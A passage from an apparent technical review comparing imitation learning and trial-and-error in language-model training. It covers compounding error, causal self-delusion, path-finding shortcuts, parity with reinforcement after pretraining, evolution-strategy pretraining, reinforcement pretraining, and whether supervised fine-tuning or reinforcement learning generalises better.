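Human text violates two of the conditions. Writers are not deterministic, since they sometimes put the book on the table and sometimes on the piano. Foster and colleagues prove that, for such experts, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the length when every step counts, but consulting the expert doesn't generally remove this requirement. It is also unlikely that any network can represent human writers exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that next-token prediction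 amplifies errors in that case. For any objective of the next-token type, the factor by which the learned model falls short of the best available one grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Other methods could in principle keep the factor constant, but may need far more computation. Compounding error is therefore a real disadvantage of learning only from recordings, though a much less certain one than the *T*² bound suggests.

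### A model that treats its own output as evidence

Another problem remains even if the imitator predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box every time. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

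When the model has to choose, it samples "box 1" with probability one half and then predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize followed every choice in the recordings. The real chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was, but the model chose without knowing. In the notation of causal inference, the recordings give P(prize | box 1) = 1, while the correct probability for the model's own choice is P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. The "do" marks an intervention, an action that someone sets independently of its usual causes.

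The mistake can outweigh contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also describe a gambling machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A somewhat unreliable expert picks the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. At first, every arm has a 20 per cent chance of being the best. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This result is three times as likely if arm 3 is one of the others, so the chance that it is the best should fall to about 8 per cent. But the expert would pick arm 3 six times as often if it were the best. A model that mistakes its own choice for the expert's therefore also multiplies the odds by six, which raises the chance to 33 per cent despite the failure.

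In one simulated run, such a model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 turns, although that arm paid out only five times and arm 1 was the best. In all three runs where the choices were treated as interventions, the model tried several arms and then mostly pulled arm 1.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a similar problem in a chatbot that takes fast-food orders. People who wrote "cheeseburgers are on the menu" usually knew the menu. Once the model has sampled this sentence, the sentence becomes part of the context, and the model treats it as if someone who knew the menu had written it. In their example, the model accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos, then goes back to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks.

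This problem does not arise when a model writes a whole text without interruption. A perfect next-token predictor reproduces the distribution of complete texts exactly, and in a story, later sentences should agree with an invented fact. The problem arises when something outside the model responds, such as a customer or a box with a frog in it. It is also smaller when the context reveals what the expert knew, for example when the prompt includes the menu.

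To avoid these delusions, the model can learn from the effects of its own actions, as in reinforcement learning, where it would find the prize only half of the time. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy without rewards, called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the right action would have been, and the model learns from the logarithmic loss on that answer. This method is much like DAgger. However, a perfect imitator would no longer need DAgger, while here the bias remains however good the model is and however much data it has. Recordings alone don't contain the expert's answer to a situation the model has created, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because their learner sees everything the expert bases its actions on.

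### A task that teacher forcing hides

A common criticism of language models is that their errors compound over a long text. If every token has a one per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87 per cent chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this argument assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well and only makes occasional errors when generating text. In that case, a program that checks the text and backtracks might correct the answer. But they constructed a task on which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to predict the next token well.

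The task is to find a path through a graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) with one-way connections. Several paths lead outwards from a central node, and only one of them ends at the goal. For example, suppose the prompt lists these connections in random order:

9→5, 7→3, 8→1, 2→9, 7→2, 3→8

The start is 7 and the goal is 1, so the answer is 7, 3, 8, 1. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 8 leads to 1, only 3 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 3.

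During training, the model has "7, 3" in its context when it has to predict 8. It can look up the connection that starts at 3 without considering the goal, and it can predict 1 after 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first step, from 7 to 3, requires the model to find which path leads to the goal.

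A model that knows only the trick gives 3 and 2 a probability of one half each. On a new graph, its loss is 0.69 nats for this token and almost nothing for the others, yet half of its complete answers are wrong. Training on the remaining error does not easily teach the model to work backwards. It could have learned the necessary steps one by one from the later tokens, but the trick already predicts those tokens, so they hardly change the weights any more. A partly correct method does not reduce the loss on the first token. If each of five steps has ten possible operations, only one of 100,000 combinations finds the right node. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under further assumptions, that the time needed to learn from the first token alone grows exponentially with the number of steps.

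They trained several models on 200,000 examples each, including GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs with *d* paths, the models succeeded about one time in *d*, the rate expected from picking a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, nearly all the models followed its path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal, which confirms that they had learned the trick.

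Training on the same answers in reverse order, from goal to start, made the task easy. Another variant replaced the answer tokens in the context with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the smaller graphs, where the models learned the last nodes first, but was too hard on the rest. Neither method has the model try a path and receive a score, so the failure shows a weakness in one way of presenting the answer. It does not by itself show that trial and error is needed.

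### Later results on path-finding

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing by slightly changing the training examples. In one version, the goal could be any node along the path. When the goal is near the start, the model has to work backwards over only one or two connections, and it can then build up to longer distances. The trick was still available, so Frydenlund concludes that models fail at the original task mainly because it offers no such intermediate problems. Models also failed at a variant that only required them to match the first and last nodes of each path, without choosing between paths, so the difficulty seems to be tracing a path rather than planning. However, these graphs had at most five paths, and none of the methods kept working on larger graphs.

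In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept teacher forcing but trained models to predict several future tokens at each position. With two paths of five nodes, ordinary training stayed at 50 per cent accuracy at every dataset size, while predicting one extra token brought accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. They also tested trees that fork at every node, where looking up the next connection is never enough to determine the answer. Ordinary training began to work on these trees, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, so this lookup shortcut explains only part of the difference.

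Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches it to find the goal. The second layer then learns to find the node that leads there. Ordinary training mixes the signals for the two layers, and the model does not discover this method. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a different objective, in which the model predicts its own next internal state, and reports close to 100 per cent accuracy on all the graphs it tests. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, since transformers can learn the solution when the objective changes.

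Rewarding guesses would not necessarily have helped. If a model has learned the trick and answers directly, its path is correct exactly when its first node is. Rewarding correct paths then pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as training it to copy the correct first node, by the identity derived earlier, so the same difficulty remains. Reinforcement learning offers something new if the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers.

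In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on its own attempts at a graph task. On graphs with three paths of three nodes, it began with a success rate of about 20 per cent and learned the task with every reinforcement-learning method they tried. On graphs with ten paths of ten nodes, it never produced a correct answer, so it received no rewards and learned nothing, even with three methods designed for rare rewards.

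The model did learn the large graphs when half of the training problems had five paths of five nodes. When the easier problems had only two paths of five nodes, it learned to explore just two branches, which didn't help on graphs with ten. The model therefore benefited from its own attempts only when some of them succeeded and the successful ones used a method that also worked on harder problems.

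### Parity: reinforcing a method learned by imitation

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which imitation provides these early successes and reinforcement turns them into reliable performance. The model receives *d* bits, each +1 or −1, and must output their parity, defined here as their product. For example, the parity of +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 is −1.

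The training data contain two kinds of answers. A short answer gives only the result, −1. A long answer gives the running product after each bit: +1, −1, +1, +1, −1. Each step of a long answer takes only one multiplication, so the model learns each step quickly. Short answers are extremely hard to learn, because changing any bit reverses the result and knowing all but one of the bits reveals nothing about it. The number of examples needed to learn parity in a single step probably grows exponentially with *d*.

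Let *p* be the proportion of examples with long answers. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data, so the pretrained model writes long answers with probability *p* and gets them right. Otherwise it writes a short answer, which is a guess and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or 62.5 per cent when *p* is a quarter.

Tsilivis and colleagues mainly test the model with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token instead of sampling. Whether this works depends on whether *p* is above or below one third. A long answer begins with the first bit. A short answer happens to equal the first bit half of the time, so the first bit is the most probable first token, with a probability of *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2. The model must then either continue or stop. Given this first token,

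probability of continuing = *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)/2 = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

probability of stopping = (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

The model is more likely to continue than to stop only if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* > 1/3. With *p* = 0.25, it continues with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6. Greedy decoding therefore always stops after one token, and the answer is right only half the time.

A transformer trained from scratch on 50 bits, with a quarter of the examples long, behaved as the calculation predicts. After about 10 million examples, its accuracy under greedy decoding was still around 50 per cent. Switching to reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final token raised accuracy to 100 per cent after a tiny fraction as many examples, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. When three quarters of the examples were long, pretraining alone succeeded quickly.

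The simplest version of the reinforcement stage is a form of rejection sampling that keeps every correct answer. All the long answers survive, but only half of the short ones, so the proportion of long answers rises from *p* to

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so one round raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.40, which is above the threshold. Even if only one example in a hundred were long, six rounds would be enough to pass the threshold.

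Tsilivis and colleagues prove both halves of this account for a simplified model made of linear predictors. Pretraining gives the model the calculated probabilities, and greedy decoding fails if *p* is below one third. Reinforcement then succeeds after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p*. The theorem uses a reward that checks every step of the answer, and it guarantees efficient learning provided long examples do not become exponentially rare as *d* grows.

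The pretrained model already writes a correct worked solution in a quarter of its sampled answers, because it has learned the method from demonstrations. Reinforcement here makes the model use this method every time, rather than teaching it how to compute parity. Removing the short examples from the training data would also solve the problem, without any attempts by the model, but someone would have to know which examples to remove. Trial and error can reveal this, since long answers succeed more often. Without any long examples, the model would only guess, and rewarding its correct guesses would again require it to learn parity in one step.

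When the switch to reinforcement came too early in pretraining, answers became longer but not always correct. With only 11 or 12 bits, pretraining alone eventually learned the task, so the separation is in the number of examples needed, not in what a transformer can represent.

Experiments on multiplication gave similar results. When the numbers had five digits and a quarter of the examples were worked out in full, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero during pretraining and rose rapidly under reinforcement. When the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the examples were worked out, the model never learned the long method from the demonstrations, and reinforcement failed too.

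*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) examines when a reward that depends only on the final token can teach a model a step-by-step method. The model receives the connections of two separate chains and a starting node, and must name the last node of the chain containing that starting node. A transformer cannot do this in a single step. The paper proves that reinforcement can teach it to follow the chain from node to node, but only with suitable training data. Prakash and Buvanesh likewise found that their model could learn the large graphs only when it also trained on the right kind of smaller ones.

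## Experiments that train next-token prediction by real trial and error

If pretraining were already trial and error, replacing its gradient with scored attempts would change little. Researchers have tried such a replacement in two ways. Some vary the model's weights at random and score each variant by how well it predicts text. Others have the model guess the next token, usually after some written reasoning, and reward it when the guess matches the text.

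### Varying the weights

Evolution strategies make randomly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and change the original by the average of the alterations, weighted by their scores. In pretraining, the score can be the log-probability that a copy gives to the recorded text. The target tokens then affect the update only through the score, so the feedback is evaluative.

On average, this gives the ordinary gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, and raising weight A by one unit improves the score by 3, while raising weight B by one unit improves it by 1. A copy with both weights raised scores 4 more than the original, so the formula credits +4 to each weight. A copy with A raised and B lowered scores 2 more, so the formula credits +2 to A and −2 to B. The credits average 3 for A and 1 for B, which match the weights' actual effects. Neither copy gives the correct credits by itself,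 because its score combines the effects of both weights.

In general, let *g*ᵢ be the effect of weight *i* on the score and *z*ᵢ its random change, either +1 or −1. The copy's score changes by Σ *g*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, so the credit for weight *i* is

*z*ᵢ · Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*z*ⱼ = *g*ᵢ + the sum of *g*ⱼ*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ over all the other weights *j*

The sum on the right averages out to zero over many trials, but in a single trial it is pure noise, and every additional weight adds a term to it. For *d* weights and *n* independent trials, the expected error is

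squared error ÷ squared length of the gradient = (*d* − 1)/*n*

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, prove this formula for small changes to the weights. A model with ten times as many weights needs about ten times as many trials for the same accuracy, and each trial takes about ten times as much computing. The computing needed for a step therefore grows with the square of the model's size. With backpropagation, according to *EA4LLM*, a complete gradient step takes two to three times as much computing as running the model once, or about as much as two or three trials, however many weights the model has.

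Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made very large numbers of trials practical with a method called EGGROLL. It generates the random changes to a matrix of weights by multiplying two random vectors, rather than drawing a separate number for every entry. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and all the copies can share most of the computation. This restricts the changes each copy can receive, but Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that it increases the noise variance for such a matrix by only 0.098 per cent. EGGROLL does not remove the noise that comes from the number of weights.

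### A small language model and a million copies

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. By their formula, the network had about 4.9 million weights. These were all whole numbers between −127 and 127, which suits a method that doesn't use gradients.

The altered copies came in pairs with opposite random changes. Both members of a pair read the same text, and the update used only which one predicted it better (+1 or −1, or 0 for a tie). A weight then moved up or down by one unit if the evidence from all the pairs was strong enough. In the largest run, each step used 1,048,576 copies, or 524,288 pairs. The copies shared 16 sequences of text, and each copy read 100 characters per step, so all the comparisons in a step were based on about 1,600 characters.

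The best test loss with evolution strategies was 3.40 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character). A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score 8. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by plain gradient descent on batches of the same size, reached 3.58. Evolution strategies did much worse with only two copies per step than with large populations.

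The error formula shows why the number of copies matters so much. With 4.9 million weights, the noise in the update is about 2,200 times as large as the signal for a single pair, but only about three times for 524,288 pairs. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that the update uses the exact difference between two scores, not just its sign.

The comparison with the transformer can't show that trial and error learns better than backpropagation. The two models had different architectures, and one used whole numbers while the other used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Plain gradient descent is also a weak baseline, since developers normally train transformers with more elaborate optimisers such as Adam. The batches were equal, but evolution strategies ran the model over a million times on each one and used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The experiment does show that trial and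 error can pretrain a small language model from random weights.

When each step used only four sequences, adding more copies eventually stopped helping, and 1,048,576 copies did no better than 262,144. This makes sense if the trials are estimating a gradient. No matter how many copies are tested on the same four sequences, their results can at best give the gradient for those sequences, which backpropagation calculates directly.

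Chaubard and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by splitting the training text into groups of similar documents and training a separate recurrent network on each group. Each network had its own score, so a random change in one no longer affected the score of another. With four networks, the formula predicts that the noise variance will fall by a factor of 4, and they measured a factor of 4.02.

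One experiment compared several models with about 8.4 million weights after about 150 GPU-hours of training. A pair of separate networks, with 64 random changes per step, reached a loss of 1.76 nats per byte. A single network reached 2.00 with 64 changes per step, 2.11 with 256 and 2.00 with 1,024. Trying more changes made each step more accurate but left time for fewer steps. A reproduction of EGGROLL in the same experiment reached 2.21.

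Even this system did not learn entirely by trial and error. In a short preliminary run, Chaubard and colleagues used exact derivatives of the cross-entropy to train the output layer, which turns the network's internal vector into scores for the possible next bytes. They then froze the layer. The error at the output is the difference between prediction and target, so they did not need to use trials to find which way to adjust its weights, and leaving this layer out reduced the number of weights that needed trials.

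*EA4LLM* reports using evolution strategies to pretrain much larger models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using only 30 copies per step. The loss fell steadily at every size, but the training text had at most 10,000 lines, and the paper doesn't compare the loss with that of gradient training. Its description of the algorithm also lists pretrained weights as the starting point. If the runs did start from those, they were fine-tuning, which is much easier for evolution strategies than learning a language from nothing.

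### When every copy is worse than the original

Evolution strategies compete well with reinforcement learning in fine-tuning. Sarkar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with 2,048 copies per step, scoring only the final answers. Its average on five benchmarks rose from 28.0 to 41.4 per cent, matching a comparable reinforcement-learning run from an earlier paper. Kaya and Hashemi then halved the number of evaluations per random change by comparing each copy with the average of the others instead of with a copy given the opposite change. In the same training time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen tests, with models of up to 14 billion weights. These tasks have no recorded answer to copy token by token, so reinforcement learning is also a form of trial and error here.

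Some of these successes used only about 30 copies per step, which seems far too few for billions of weights. One explanation is that a pretrained model has many good variants nearby, so a small sample contains some improvements and the update moves towards them. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* shows that this can't be the whole explanation. The paper trained 7-billion-parameter models on small Sudoku puzzles and a number game, with 30 copies per step, and counted the copies that scored better than the original. Partway through training, this number fell to zero and stayed there or close to it, but the original kept improving.

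The formula makes this possible because it compares the copies only with each other. Suppose the original solves 60 per cent of the puzzles and its copies solve between 48 and 54 per cent, with an average of 51. The update moves towards the changes that led to 54 per cent and away from those that led to 48, even though all of them lowered the score. In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes drawn in the same way have almost exactly the same length, so their size alone does similar damage to every copy. The copies score differently because some of their changes also point slightly in a helpful direction.

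Averaging then removes much of the damage, because the helpful component of the update stays the same size on average while the useless component shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. But for a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, by the paper's calculation, each step still moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the helpful one, though a pretrained model tolerates this surprisingly well.

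Smaller random changes sometimes produced copies that were better than the original, but training with them made much less progress because noise in the score hid the differences between directions. Following only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to the length of a normal step, improved the model less than following the average did.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes evolution strategies as variation followed by selection, which ordinarily means keeping the better variants. The original evolution strategy of the 1960s compared one parent with one offspring and kept whichever was better. With random changes of the same size, this rule could have made progress at the start of these runs. Later, hardly any copy scored better than the model it was copied from, so the rule would have rejected nearly every copy and left the model almost unchanged.

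The modern method is still trial and error, since it makes varied attempts and learns only from their scores. But it uses the attempts to estimate which direction of change raises the score, then discards them all. In this respect it is closer to gradient descent than to natural selection, although it finds that direction by experiment rather than calculating it by backpropagation.

### Rewarding the right next token

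Another way to turn pretraining into trial and error is to vary the model's output. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed at Microsoft Research, the model receives the beginning of a text, writes reasoning about how the text might continue, then predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of several tokens also counts as correct if the text continues with exactly those tokens.

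This training has nearly all the features of trial and error that ordinary pretraining lacks. The model can make different attempts in the same context, and the only feedback is whether each one was right. Its own reasoning becomes part of the context for its prediction. However, the next exercise still comes from the recorded text, whatever the model answered.

Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that already had training in step-by-step reasoning. They trained it further on text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, using a smaller model to filter out tokens that were easy to predict. For each remaining position, the larger model made eight attempts of up to about 8,000 tokens each. The main run had 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, for a total of about two million attempts.

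They tested the trained model on 200 other problems from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of tokens predicted correctly, grouped by how uncertain the model was about them before this training.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Before, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

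Training therefore made reasoning useful for a task in which it had badly hurt performance. The model probably did poorly at first partly because it misunderstood the task. In a test before training, it made at least one correct prediction in eight attempts only 8.5 per cent of the time with the prompt that Dong and colleagues used, and 19 per cent of the time with a clearer prompt. With the original prompt, more than nine in ten positions would have produced no reward at first, and so no update.

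The gain of about three percentage points on hard tokens is harder to interpret. The reinforced model could write thousands of tokens before predicting one, while the comparison model answered immediately. The reinforced model had also practised on similar mathematical text. A fairer comparison would use a model that had continued ordinary pretraining on the same text. Dong and colleagues trained such a model, but they compared it on solving problems, not on predicting tokens. Accuracy started at 51.2 per cent, then fell to 10.7 with continued pretraining and rose to 56.3 with reinforcement. It probably fell because the human solutions in the collection don't contain the long reasoning the model had previously learned to write, so copying them taught it to stop reasoning at length.

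The reward also trains the model toward a different result than the pretraining loss does. As the books example showed, a plain reward for matching encourages the model to always name the most likely word and lose its information about the others, a change that can't be seen in its accuracy.

### Rewarding a useful thought or a sentence with the right meaning

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the reasoning instead of the guess. The model writes a thought, and the software then measures how much probability the model gives to the recorded token after that thought. The reward is

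ln *p*(target, given the context and the thought) − ln *p*(target, given the context alone)

An averaged copy of the model's recent versions supplies the second probability.

Suppose the text is "She put the book on the piano", and the model gives "piano" a probability of 0.05 when it generates no thought first. If the model first generates the thought that she may be about to practise, and the probability rises to 0.20, the reward is ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.39. If another thought lowers the probability to 0.025, the reward is about −0.69. Reinforcement Pre-Training would give both attempts a reward of 0 if neither ended by predicting "piano".

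RLP trains next-token prediction by trial and error. For each context, it samples several thoughts, each leading to a different forecast, and reinforces the thoughts whose forecasts were better than average. Ordinary pretraining produces only one forecast per context. RLP uses the recorded token only to score each attempt. It does not include the ordinary next-token loss, and its updates change only the probabilities of the words in the thought.

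In their main comparison that took computation into account, Hatamizadeh and colleagues used RLP to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 170 million tokens of text about reasoning. Its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 34.2 to 43.4 per cent. Ordinary pretraining reached 35.0 per cent on the same text, and 38.0 per cent with the same amount of computation, which was enough for 6 billion tokens. RLP got through much less text with that computation because the model had to generate several long thoughts for every token scored, even though RLP scored only one randomly chosen token per document. When thoughts were limited to 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5 per cent.

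The method also worked on larger models. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP for 250 million tokens. Its benchmark average was 61.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for a version trained on another 200 billion tokens in the ordinary way instead. After both had gone through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 (68.1 against 65.3). On science questions with sampled answers, the version without RLP scored higher, 66.9 against 64.8. Later training would therefore have provided much of the advantage anyway. For a 14-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average from 60.7 to 65.0.

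Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, train a model to predict whole sentences. The model reasons, then predicts the next sentence, and a second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the actual continuation. In a related exercise, the model fills in a missing sentence using the text on both sides. It makes eight attempts at each exercise.

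This reward differs most from the pretraining loss, because a paraphrase can earn the full reward. If the recorded text is "She sat down and began to play", then "She took her seat and started playing" counts as a success, whereas cross-entropy would push the model towards the recorded words. But the reward depends on the judge. Li and colleagues first compared each prediction with a single recorded sentence, which was too strict because the model's predictions often covered more than one. They now show the judge several recorded sentences and ask whether the prediction matches the beginning of that passage.

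| Method | What the model tries | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Reasoning and a next token | An exact match with the text |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | A thought before the next token | A higher probability for the recorded token |
| Li and colleagues | Reasoning and a sentence | The same meaning, according to a judge model |

Qwen3-4B-Base needed some supervised fine-tuning before it could follow the instructions for the exercise. The sentence method then raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 59.7 to 64.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 20.6 to 27.2 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. After the versions with and without sentence training both received reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, they scored 29.9 and 27.6 per cent respectively on the competition problems.

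Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared their method, RLP, with Reinforcement Pre-Training on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. When both methods scored the same number of tokens, RLP averaged 42.9 per cent on the benchmarks, against 35.7 for Reinforcement Pre-Training. When both were trained on the same text, which gave Reinforcement Pre-Training more scored tokens, the difference was smaller, at 43.4 against 41.7. One would expect RLP to have an advantage, because a graded reward can let the model learn from attempts that a strict matching test would all count as failures. However, the benchmarks measure how well the models answer exam questions, not how well they predict text.

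All three methods need a model that can already write. An untrained model would produce random tokens as its reasoning and would almost never predict the right next token. The experiments therefore replace at most the last part of pretraining, after ordinary next-token prediction has taught the model to write.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) does start two models from random weights, but it uses reinforcement only to train the model that produces the training data. This generator model writes small computer programs, and a learner model trains on their output. The generator learns which programs to write by trial and error, while the learner still learns by error correction, using the ordinary next-token loss.

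### Gradient descent and the choice between training runs

One could object that gradient descent also tries out weights. Every step creates a new version of the model, and the next batch of text tests it. Because each batch is a random sample, some steps make the model worse.

An evolution strategy can't take a step without the scores of its copies, because the random changes by themselves contain no information about the text. Gradient descent doesn't need a score, because the gradient at the output is *p* − *y*, the probabilities minus the target, which a program can compute without calculating the loss. Developers record the loss to monitor training, but recording it doesn't affect the next step. Gradient descent also evaluates no alternatives before each step, whereas EGGROLL compared half a million pairs for a single step.

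Developers, by contrast, select by trial when they compare whole training runs. In one such search, Chaubard and colleagues tried five combinations of step size and size of random change on both the divided and the undivided network, each with three sets of random numbers, for a total of 30 runs. They chose the settings with the lowest loss on validation text, which the models had not trained on, and only then measured the loss on separate test text. The divided network had the lower test loss with all three sets of random numbers, by 0.04 nats per byte on average.

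This is selection in the full sense, because only the best run is kept and the others have no influence on the final model. It also has the typical limits of selection. Choosing one of five settings provides at most 2.3 bits of information, and a setting that nobody tried can't be chosen. For both networks, the best step size was the smallest one tried, so an even smaller one might have been better.

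Selecting by score also favours lucky results, which is why Chaubard and colleagues kept their test text separate. In one fine-tuning experiment, however, Sarkar and colleagues chose the best saved version of a 7-billion-parameter model by its score on a 2024 mathematics competition, then included that score in their results. Part of that score may come from choosing a version that happened to do well on those particular problems.

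## Experiments that train one model by imitation and by reinforcement

Few researchers have tried to replace the pretraining gradient, but many have compared imitation with trial and error after pretraining. They train some copies of a pretrained model on written answers and others on scores for their own answers, then give all the copies the same tests. Training on written answers, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining, so these experiments also provide evidence about what that loss does to a model.

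The results are hard to interpret because the two methods usually differ both in who writes the answers and in what information the feedback contains. Either difference could explain why the trained models behave differently.

### Generalisation to changed tasks

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They used a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that can read images. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model followed walking directions through a city, answering with compass directions during training and with phrases such as "slightly left" in the test.

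Chu and colleagues first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning. They then continued from that checkpoint with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal compute for each. The table gives the percentage of correct games, except for the new direction words, where it gives the percentage of correct single steps.

| Change in the test | Starting checkpoint | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
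|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black ones | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |

The runs differed in the source of the answers and the kind of feedback, but reinforcement learning also let the model revise an answer several times after reading a message from the checking program. With ten attempts, its success rate with the new card values rose by 5.99 percentage points, compared with only 0.48 with one attempt. Practice at revising therefore accounts for much of the improvement in the card game, but it doesn't explain why more fine-tuning made the model worse.

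In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, with "up", "down", "left" and "right" as the possible answers. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 98 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, but none when the prompt asked for numbers instead of these words. In another test, the prompt asked for numbers but the program still accepted only the words, and the model solved 93 per cent. It had learned to play Sokoban, but it ignored the instruction about how to answer because that instruction had been the same in every training example.

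Lin and colleagues solved this problem without reinforcement learning. They replaced the four direction words with random words in each example and stated their meanings in the prompt. Success with unfamiliar direction words rose from zero to between 84 and 92 per cent. Varied instructions weren't enough for harder tasks. In the card game, they hardly helped when card values exceeded 10, and training also required examples with worked reasoning. With both, fine-tuning reached 89 per cent on card values 11, 12 and 13, compared with 80 per cent for reinforcement learning. On large Sokoban grids with two boxes, fine-tuning reached 40 per cent and reinforcement learning 10 per cent.

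But the reinforcement-learning runs were not very strong. The Llama version solved only 43 per cent of Sokoban puzzles of the type it had trained on. The Sokoban reward also required the model to match the expert's move, so an equally good move could count as wrong. The worked reasoning that the fine-tuned models copied came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had first practised each task by reinforcement learning, so trial and error had helped to produce their examples.

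The number of examples also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. But the reinforced model had learned from eight attempts per problem. Fine-tuning on 39,000 solutions, the number of correct attempts in the reinforcement-learning run, closed most of the gap. With 138,000 solutions, the total number of attempts, fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning. It did better when 90 per cent of the solutions came from the reinforced model and 10 per cent from the larger Qwen3-14B.

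About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, and the model learned to copy them as if they were right. Hou and colleagues suggest that these solutions still contained useful steps. They also found that larger sets included more of the rarer methods of solving a problem, and that models trained on those sets used these methods more often in other subjects. The verdicts still played a part, because the reinforced model had learned from them before it wrote most of the solutions in the best mixture.

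Some of the differences in this experiment may reflect answer formatting more than reasoning. Several fine-tuned models scored between 1 and 4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while the reinforced model scored 45.7 per cent. The test's questions have at most ten options, so random guessing would score higher than these fine-tuned models did. They had probably stopped giving their answers in the expected format.

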